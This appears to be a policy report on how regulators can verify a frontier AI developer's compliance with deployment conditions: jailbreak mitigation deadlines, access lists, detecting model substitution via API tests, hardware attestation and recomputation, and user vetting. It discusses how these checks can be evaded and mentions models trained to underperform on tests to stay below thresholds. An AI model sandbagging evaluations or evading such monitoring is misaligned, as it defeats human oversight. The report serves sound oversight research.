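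Anthropic has proposed a scale that could fill part of this gap. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. If the condition gave it 24 hours, an inspector could compare the time of confirmation with the time of the first mitigation. Anthropic could still delay confirming the severity, so the deadline should probably run from when it receives the report. Outside researchers who submit jailbreaks through a public reward programme would have their own record of that date.

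The commitment to work on protocols and standards would be very hard to break, because Anthropic could attend every meeting for a year without agreeing to anything and still claim to have kept it. An inspector could more easily check for a named document with a due date. Anthropic's announcement on 30 June is more specific in places. Anthropic promises government testers early access to some new models and their safeguards, and the testers would know whether they got it before the release. However, the promise covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic does not specify who decides which models qualify or how many days the testers will get.

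Reporting malicious activity is the most promising of the three, because a breach would be an incident in Anthropic's records with no matching report to the government. But the government has only the reports, so if none arrive for a month, it can't tell whether there was no malicious activity, Anthropic missed it, or Anthropic found it and didn't report it.

The commitment also needs to define "malicious". Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. If every blocked request counted, a service that blocks requests in 5% of its million daily sessions would generate 50,000 reports a day. If only confirmed attacks counted, Anthropic would control the number of reports by deciding what to confirm. A workable rule might require a report within 72 hours whenever Anthropic bans an account for attempting a cyberattack. An inspector could then compare the reports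 with the list of bans.

Officials could also plant incidents by sending malicious-looking requests from ordinary accounts and checking whether Anthropic reports them. If Anthropic failed to report 1 incident in 10, planting 29 would give a 95% chance that at least one went unreported. This works only if the incidents clearly meet the definition and the company can't recognise the planted accounts.

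Commerce can bring the controls back whenever "circumstances change", without having to prove any of this. That helps a regulator with little evidence, but it gives Anthropic less reason to believe that keeping its commitments will protect it. The four members of Congress had asked what criteria would lead the department to lift the controls, and who would decide, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). After the 26 June letter, Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, still found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

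Commerce had less than three weeks, and a broad commitment does cover dangers that nobody thought to list. Britain's general nuclear conditions work because each company has its own written arrangements that inspectors can check. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to file written procedures for each commitment within a month, but no public report of the June letters mentions such a requirement.

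### A deployment card for each model

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a formal place for such detail. Its scheme follows how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing.

To get the permission required before training, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would progress and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a model deployment card, setting out the conditions under which the developer could legally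 deploy the model, and instructions for continued safety, setting out the safety and security measures required afterwards.

The instructions closely resemble the instructions for continued airworthiness that an aircraft manufacturer must supply, which cover what to inspect, how often, and when to replace critical parts. For Fable 5, a card might list the permitted endpoints and the classifiers that must run on each. The instructions might require a weekly test of every classifier on every endpoint and set a deadline for the results to reach the regulator.

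*Certified Safe* acknowledges that it will be hard to write requirements that are both specific enough to test and broad enough to ensure safety, and to design reliable experiments for them. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare that load with the forces expected in flight, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's resistance to jailbreaks. These difficulties mostly affect decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. A regulator can still check that the required classifiers are running, even if experts disagree about whether they are sufficient.

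The speed of change is a bigger problem for the card itself. An aircraft's certified design changes slowly, and the FAA must approve changes to it, using a simpler procedure for minor ones. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch. Without a rule for such updates, the card would soon be out of date, but requiring approval for every update would delay urgent fixes.

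No regulator appears to have adopted the deployment card by the end of October 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but it does not require a separate approval, with its own conditions, for each model. Lutnick's 26 June letter came closest, because it named a model and attached a list of permitted users. It resembles one line of a card, but it did not include instructions for checking compliance afterwards.

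### Rewriting "available only to trusted partners"

Lutnick permitted "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and OpenAI used the same phrase that day when it announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6. An inspector could not check the condition "available only to trusted partners" because it doesn't define who is trusted or what counts as available. Rewriting it so that it can be checked takes six steps.

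A served model may include weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds), instructions, classifiers and endpoints, so the drafter should first specify exactly which of these the condition covers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so restricting the weights to trusted partners would take Fable 5 away from the public. If the condition restricted only the name "Mythos 5", the company could switch off Fable 5's classifiers for a favoured customer and claim that it had complied. The condition should therefore restrict the weights when they are served without the required classifiers.

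The condition should depend on facts an inspector can observe, such as whether an organisation is on a dated list and whether an account belongs to it, rather than on trust, which nobody can observe. It also needs a threshold. If a computer can check every account, the threshold can be zero accounts from unlisted organisations. If inspectors can check only a sample, as with the people who use an account, the condition should state what share of outsiders among them the check must be able to detect.

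The condition must also name the records and who keeps them, because Anthropic can't produce a log that only Amazon or a customer has. The reporting interval then limits how long a breach can last before the regulator has a chance to notice it. Finally, a rule for changes settles who may alter the list, the classifiers or the endpoints, and how quickly the company must act on an alteration. With invented dates and limits, the result might read:

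> (1) "Restricted model" means the weights registered with the regulator on 1 July, or any adapted or retrained version of them, served with any classifier in Schedule A missing. (2) The company may serve the restricted model only to accounts held by organisations in Schedule B, and only through the endpoints in Schedule C. (3) Those organisations may give access only to their employees and named contractors, and may not build the model into products that outsiders use. (4) Answering even one request from an account not held by a Schedule B organisation is a breach. If the regulator removes an organisation from Schedule B, the company must end that organisation's access within 24 hours. (5) The company and its cloud partners must log the account, time, endpoint, model version and active classifiers for every request, and keep the logs for a year. Each organisation must keep a dated list of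 its users. (6) The company and its cloud partners must send the regulator their account lists every Monday, and report any breach within 24 hours of finding it. (7) The regulator must number and date every version of the schedules. The company needs written consent to add an endpoint or remove a classifier, and must report any other change to a classifier on the day of the change.

Suppose Schedule B has 120 organisations with 400 accounts between them. A computer can compare the account lists with the schedule in seconds, so the inspector doesn't need to sample them. To check clause 3, the inspector could draw 300 people at random from the organisations' user lists and confirm that each works for the organisation that listed them. If all 300 do, the share of outsiders on those lists is probably below 1%. An unlisted account opened on Monday afternoon could operate for almost a week before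 it appeared in a report. If that is too long, the regulator can ask for daily lists, which would take little extra work.

None of these records contains a prompt or an answer, so the condition could apply even to customers who don't allow Anthropic to keep their data. The check still depends on honest logs. A company that secretly ran an extra endpoint, or a partner that shared its login with another firm, could pass the comparison.

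The rewritten condition also does not determine which companies should be on the list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials can use an account log to confirm that a company used the model, but they still have to judge whether that company was a sensible choice.

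A company can follow the text of a detailed condition while defeating its purpose. For example, it might keep every classifier in Schedule A running but make one so lenient that it blocks almost nothing. Clause 7 requires the company only to report that change. A regulator would probably also want a general duty not to weaken the safeguards, though this would be harder to check than the list of accounts.

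### Conditions the public cannot read

Ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to point away from licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

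The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. Less than two weeks later, however, Commerce used export-control law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, found no penalties for developers that stay out of the framework, although they might lose government contracts or early access to models. After what had happened to Anthropic, other developers also had reason to wonder what might happen if they refused. Still, the framework can't be enforced like a licence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

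The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. The logging rule is the easiest part to check because it specifies both an activity and a record of it. But the rule protects the model before release, and does not show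 whether a company meets its conditions afterwards.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. This secrecy rules out most outside checking. The West Virginia researchers could show that Volkswagen's cars exceeded the emissions limit because the limit was public. An engineer at a cloud company who notices an unfamiliar firm using a restricted model can't tell whether this is a breach without knowing who is allowed to use it. Secrecy also lets the government relax or waive a condition without anyone outside finding out. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary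 rules" for such an important technology.

There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them so that it stays below the threshold. Volkswagen's engineers could write their cheating software because they knew exactly how the laboratory test ran. A public list of companies with access to Mythos 5 would also show hackers whose accounts to steal. And developers may share more about their models' weaknesses if they trust officials to keep what they share private.

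These reasons justify hiding the test questions, the partners' names and any unfixed flaws, but not the rest of a condition, such as which part of the model it covers, who keeps the logs and how often the company reports. The government could publish the seven clauses above and keep Schedule B confidential. It could also publish the number of approved organisations and the date of each change to the list, and let an independent inspector read the names. An outsider still couldn't identify an unapproved customer, but could recognise an unapproved endpoint or a missing classifier as a breach.

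The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that it did so in October. It did publish a one-page accord that Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of supervision and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

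Publication may still give the accord some force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public commitment. The FTC would have a fairly simple case against a company that hired no auditor, but showing that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder because the accord uses that word without defining it.

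Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies and that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, was meeting for the first time in the last week of October to consider how existing laws apply to them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the group was created on 4 October and that its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

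## Confirming that the model being served is the approved one

A regulator approves a model based on its test results, which apply only to the model tested. If the company later serves a different model under the same name, nobody has measured how well that model resists jailbreaks or how much it could help with a cyberattack. An inspector therefore has to confirm which model is being served before checking anything else about it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model passes an audit, and whose customers then want assurance that the company is still using the audited model on them.

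Model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one named or approved, has several ordinary causes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to reduce memory and computing. It might also send requests to a less busy variant when the main model is overloaded. Faults can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the service from choosing the most likely words, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. The weights were presumably correct, but the served model did not behave like the one Anthropic had tested.

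Most researchers who study substitution take the customer's perspective and assume that the substitute is cheaper. A regulator also has to worry about a newer and stronger model that nobody has approved, which would usually cost the company more to run. Some methods don't cover this case. For example, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) excludes substitutions that raise the provider's costs.

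### Testing from outside

For an outside test, the inspector needs an account on the endpoint and a reference copy of the approved model. The inspector collects answers from the endpoint and checks whether the reference copy could plausibly have produced them. A single answer is weak evidence, because a model generates text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time, so the inspector has to compare many answers statistically.

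Anyone can run a reference copy of a model with published weights. For a closed model such as Fable 5, Anthropic would have to give the regulator a copy or let inspectors use one on Anthropic's premises. The inspectors would also have to exclude requests that Fable 5 is allowed to pass to another model.

Cai and colleagues tried the available tests on open models, mostly to detect quantised copies, and most of the tests failed. Asking a model what it is works for the family name, but questions about its size or quantisation got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. Earlier researchers had trained software to recognise models by their style. It told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues trained similar software to tell models from their quantised copies, it scored about 50%, no better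 than guessing.

Benchmark scores were not much better, because an inspector who ran the tests once could not tell whether Llama 3 70B or its quantised copy had answered. The original scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and the copy scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%.

Model equality testing compares whole sets of answers. The inspector sends the same prompts repeatedly to the endpoint and the reference copy, and counts how often two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should agree about as often as answers from the same set. The inspector then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how large a gap chance could produce. Cai and colleagues found that the test worked on some larger models when the provider had replaced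 all the answers. When only 20% came from the quantised copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. On smaller models, it detected complete replacement less than 20% of the time.

Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, are a better signal. They respond to small changes in the weights, but the provider has to supply them. In March 2025, OpenAI gave customers log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic gave none. A regulator could address this by making access to log-probabilities a condition of approval.

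*API-TAIL* (2026) gets further with text alone, by asking how surprising each answer is to the approved model. The inspector feeds the answer through the reference copy, which gives a probability for every token. The surprisal s of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The reference copy also gives the average surprisal H to expect at that point, and its variance σ², if the approved model were choosing the token itself. The score for the whole answer is

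z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Suppose an answer from the approved model has an expected total surprisal of 60, with a standard deviation of 5. If the actual total is 80, then z is 4, and the approved model would rarely produce such an answer.

Honest providers complicate this check because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. API-TAIL therefore finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero, which removes any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the inspector runs the approved model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in no more than 5% of honest audits, and takes the largest. For 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 atypical answers.

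The evaluation used 143,955 responses from 26 ordinary commercial endpoints and six substitute models. The endpoints served two medium-sized open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was well under 1% for most endpoints and 6.9% for the worst one. At 6.9%, a weekly audit would raise a false alarm about an honest provider three or four times a year, so a first alarm should lead to a repeat test rather than a penalty. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took at most about eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

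The evaluation measured detection by mixing answers from a substitute into answers from the approved model. For Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and answers of ordinary length, the results depend heavily on which substitute was used.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Detected when 5% of answers are replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
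| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows that API-TAIL almost never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. This is worrying for a regulator because a company that serves its next model before approval would be making a similar swap between neighbouring releases, which an inspector could easily miss. API-TAIL also passed endpoints that used heavily quantised weights when the answers were short.

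The threshold has to be high because the inspector doesn't know the provider's settings. Some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When the evaluation left these penalties out of its list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. A regulator could require the provider to disclose its settings, which would shorten the list and probably allow a lower threshold.

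Audits of commercial endpoints have found mismatches. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unverified services that offer access to leading models, and found that some made deceptive claims about the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which the model's use of software tools at some vendors was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference copy. These cases concern third parties and don't show that a leading developer has served the wrong model on its own endpoint. They are still relevant to a conditional approval that covers cloud partners, since any of those partners could be running the wrong model.

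All outside tests fail against a provider that can recognise the inspector's requests and reserve the approved model for them.

### Attestation

With attestation, the hardware provides a signed statement of what it has loaded, so the regulator doesn't need to study the model's answers to identify it. When it approves a model, the regulator first computes a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of the file changes.

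The company then loads the weights on a server with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual sequence. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the program it loads into the protected area. The chip puts this hash in a report, which it signs with a key tied to the hardware. The regulator checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker and compares the hash with a reference value, which it must already have.

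The program must also hash the weights. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes both the base model and its adapter once at start-up, then reuses the result for every answer. The signed statement also includes a number that is new each time, so nobody can present last month's statement as today's. The regulator needs to check the program's hash as well, because the weights' hash is only as reliable as the program that computed it.

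The loss of speed is fairly small when engineers configure the system well. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on an Nvidia H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, the protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer, and the first token arrived 9% later. Guo and colleagues cite a higher figure of about 20% for the same type of chip.

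*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with untuned standard software. The measurements are well controlled because they compare protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. However, Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of this technology. They did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected server takes, and they assumed that the protection is secure.

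A matching hash identifies a file but, as Imamura stresses, does not show how the file behaves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) likewise says that a commitment to a model does not establish its quality, and adds that good scores are not proof of the model's identity. The regulator needs the earlier test results to connect the hash to a model that it has examined.

The weights are also only one part of the served model, and their hash would be the same for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An adapter, new instructions or a different routing rule could change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. To attest the served model, the company would also have to measure all of these and the classifiers.

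Every update to a classifier would then need a new reference value, which the company could file when it reports the change. But a file's hash changes completely whether the company has corrected a spelling mistake or removed a filter, so someone still has to examine the new version.

Imamura proposes a way to confirm that a server is running approved software without showing the regulator the company's code. The company gives its code to an auditing program that runs in a protected environment, and the hardware signs the results together with the code's hash. A second protected program builds the software from the code and signs a record linking the two. The regulator can then confirm that the software running on the server came from the code that passed the audit. Imamura built a prototype of the auditing step, using a security scanner on Python code. The company could run many audits and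 show only the favourable ones, so the regulator should specify which audit it wants.

An attestation report also covers only the machine that produced it. If a company has 1,000 attested servers and ten unattested ones, the reports from the 1,000 would all be correct and the regulator would learn nothing about the other ten. The regulator therefore needs evidence that links each answer to an attested server.

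A signed receipt can link an answer to the model that produced it. In *EigenAI* (2026), the operator signs a receipt containing a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and the model's identifier. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The customer's copy stops the operator from changing its account later, but the receipt could still name the wrong model. A receipt is better evidence when attested hardware signs it, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, where the signature ties together the input, the model's hash and the output. The hardware can sign one combined hash for a whole batch, so larger batches require less signing work per answer.

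Attestation requires trusting the chip maker instead of the company. Song points out that it depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that it does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip would therefore have gaps in coverage. Physical attacks are also a concern, because the company or its cloud partner houses the machines. Imamura excludes these attacks from the security analysis but acknowledges that cheap ones exist.

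*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys. The hardware could enforce a condition on deployment by allowing a model to run only on approved devices with specified safeguards in place. The proposal is a research programme, however, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

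### Recomputing a sample of answers

A regulator can also check answers that the company has already served by recomputing a sample of them. The company keeps a log of requests and answers, and commits to it by giving the regulator a hash of the log. The regulator then picks entries at random and reruns the requests on a trusted copy of the approved model.

In *VeriLLM* (2025), the records to be checked are chosen at random only after the provider has posted its commitments, so the provider can't know which ones to prepare. Only requests in the log can be sampled, but receipts help show whether the log is complete. If inspectors send 300 ordinary requests, keep the receipts and find all 300 in the log, the share of missing requests is probably below 1%.

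The regulator can't rely on the served model giving exactly the same answers as the approved one, even when the two are identical, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the result depends on the order in which they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they do billions of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests being processed at the same time.

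These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a small error can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services with the same setting, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

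Researchers avoid the problem of diverging answers by running the regulator's copy of the model on the logged answer instead of having it generate a new one. At each position, the copy computes which token it would have produced given the logged text up to that point. A disagreement at one token therefore does not affect the comparison at the next. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times.

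The regulator still has to account for the model's deliberate randomness. A computer generates it from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues use this to reconstruct each choice of token. In the common method they study, the model gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random amount generated from the seed to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. The regulator repeats the calculation and measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest one.

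For example, the regulator's copy might give "river" a total of 8.31 and "stream" 8.29. If the logged answer has "stream", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but a gap of 4 would be much harder to explain. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

To decide how large a gap to tolerate, the researchers ran the correct model on different GPUs and divided the work between them in different ways. They averaged the scores over many tokens and compared the averages with those from incorrect configurations, allowing a 1% false alarm rate. With 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, the method could distinguish a model from a heavily quantised copy almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as rounding only the model's working memory of the conversation,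 typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The regulator has to decide which differences from the reference to accept. On one of the three models tested, a widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as the rounded working memory did, and the researchers left it out of their honest group for their main results. Including it would have made small breaches harder to find. A condition should therefore list the acceptable chips and software, and a shorter list makes the check more sensitive. EigenAI fixes the hardware and software completely, so a rerun gives an identical answer and any difference is a breach. A company that serves millions of people on several kinds of machine would find that hard to do everywhere.

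Activation fingerprints need fewer tokens. These are compressed records of the model's internal calculations, which the company stores with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues could identify a heavily quantised model from as few as two tokens. The fingerprints show that the approved model processed the text but not that it generated the answer, so an inspector also needs the seed to confirm where the answer came from.

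Someone has to hold the trusted copy of the model, and companies will be reluctant to send valuable weights to a government office. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a separate verification server on isolated hardware, which checks the traffic without slowing the machines that serve customers. They designed it to catch an intruder who smuggles weights out inside ordinary answers, but it would also detect a different model. A regulator could seal such a server inside the company's data centre, so that neither the weights nor the customers' conversations would leave the building. One of the researchers on both projects works at Anthropic.

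In IMMACULATE, the company does the recomputing itself and proves the result. It commits to the weights in advance, and with every answer it sends a commitment to the scores used to choose the tokens. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands proof for those requests. The proof shows how far the committed scores are from those of the approved model, without revealing the weights. Because the auditor checks only its own requests, the method also works for customers whose data nobody retains.

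Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer. Guo and colleagues describe the method as not relying on trusted hardware, but their prototype computes its proofs in a protected environment on an ordinary processor. The prototype doesn't need special GPUs, but the auditor still has to trust the processor's maker.

Purely mathematical proofs would remove that need too. Song, an independent researcher, built a system that proves properties of a single answer while keeping the weights and hidden instructions secret. Proving one configuration took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At its default setting, the system also accepts answers in which just under half the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as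 much computation.

### When 1% of requests go to another model

Suppose a company serves a million requests a day and sends 10,000 of them, or 1%, to an unapproved model. Under the sampling rule, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those requests, provided that every check of such a request detects the unapproved model. The methods differ mainly in how reliably they detect it.

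API-TAIL is far too insensitive to detect an endpoint that sends 1% of its requests to another model. A batch of 200 requests would contain two answers from the other model on average, and the alarm requires at least six atypical answers. A larger batch might not help, because the threshold rises with batch size. By a rough calculation, a threshold of five in 200 allows for a legitimate configuration in which 1% or more of the approved model's answers look atypical. An endpoint whose approved model gives few atypical answers could therefore send 1% of its requests to another model and stay below the threshold, however many answers the inspector collected. The evaluation did not test any share below 5%.

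With attestation, detection depends on whether answers carry receipts. If the inspector has only the servers' reports, and the other model runs on a server that the company has not listed, the reports will not reveal it. If every answer must come with a receipt signed by approved hardware, the first of the 10,000 answers will lack a valid one. Customers' software could check every receipt automatically, so the breach could be detected within minutes. An inspector who relied on test requests instead would need the usual 299.

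The number of recomputation checks needed depends on how often a single rerun reveals a substitute model. Guo and colleagues use the usual sampling formula with p = αd, where α is the share of requests sent to the substitute and d is the chance that one check recognises such a request. They measured d for two open models replaced by much smaller ones and for four replaced by quantised copies. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, but the formula also works for 1%.

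| What answers the 1% of requests | Chance that one check recognises it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A much smaller model, in the best result | 99% | about 300 |
| A much smaller model, in the worst result | 42% | about 710 |
| A quantised copy, in the worst result | 1.3% | about 23,000 |

Each check had an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Over 710 checks, the chance of any false alarm is less than 1%, so a single finding would be strong evidence. Over 23,000 checks, the chance rises to about one in five, so the inspector would want a second finding before accusing anyone.

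Each proof takes 400 times the work of an ordinary answer, so 710 proofs take as long as 284,000 answers, though on cheaper processors. A regulator with its own copy of the weights could rerun 710 logged answers for less than it cost to produce them. Keeping the weights private is therefore expensive for the company, and a sealed verification server looks like the better option for a model that serves millions. A substitute from the same family would probably be harder to recognise than the much smaller models in the table, as it was for API-TAIL. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested neighbouring releases.

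| Method | Access required | Breach found | Readiness for use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of answers (*API-TAIL*) | An account and a reference copy of the weights | Usually 10% of answers from a clearly different model; can miss a neighbouring release completely | Ready for open models; for closed ones, the company must provide a copy |
| Attestation of servers | Approved hashes and a signed report from each server | Wrong weights or software on a listed server | Available on some commercial chips, at a cost of about 1–3% in speed if well configured |
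| Attestation with a receipt for each answer | The same, plus the receipts | Any answer from an unapproved configuration, if someone checks its receipt | Designs exist, but every server needs suitable hardware |
| Recomputation by the regulator | Logged requests, answers and seeds, and a trusted copy of the weights | 1% of answers from a much smaller model in about 300–700 checks, if reruns are as sensitive as IMMACULATE's | Working software, tested on open models of up to 30 billion parameters |
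| Recomputation by the company, with proof (Guo and colleagues) | An account and the company's commitments | The same, in about 300–700 checks; a quantised copy may take 23,000 | Prototype; each proof takes 400–900 times as long as the answer |
| Mathematical proof for each answer (Song) | The request, the answer, the proof and the company's commitment | Answers in which at least half of the computation is wrong, at the default setting | Not ready for large models |

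## Checking who has access

An inspector who knows which model is running still has to find out who can use it. Compliance with a condition such as "only approved security firms may use this model" depends on who holds the account, whether that person or firm qualifies, who actually uses the account, and whether the holder passes access on to anyone else.

An inspector needs separate evidence of whether a firm exists, what work it does, who is using the model, and what the firm uses it for. For example, clients pay a penetration-testing firm to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The firm's registration number shows that it exists, but not that it does any security work. If it does, the person using the model might still be a former employee who kept a password. Even if every user is on the staff, the firm could be building the model into a product that it sells to anybody.

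### How laboratories vet users

AI laboratories check identity much as banks do. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users must present a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI also uses Persona, for security researchers who want fewer restrictions. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's process combines a government ID check with the know-your-customer checks that banks run on new clients and with signals such as the health of the user's device. A passport would also establish nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to do in June.

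Most accounts get a lighter check. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS can all trace requests to an authenticated account, but distinguishes this from full know-your-customer checks. Ansari also rates each safeguard against twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in their resources and in whether they build, deploy, use or retrain the model. Account identity is relevant to six of them, and is rated adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

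Confirming that someone qualifies takes more evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity blocks. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three levels.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | What the applicant must show | Target for a decision |
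|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity, and a description of the security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Also proof of offensive security work, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | Also authority to test critical systems, and a need that the lower tier does not meet | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

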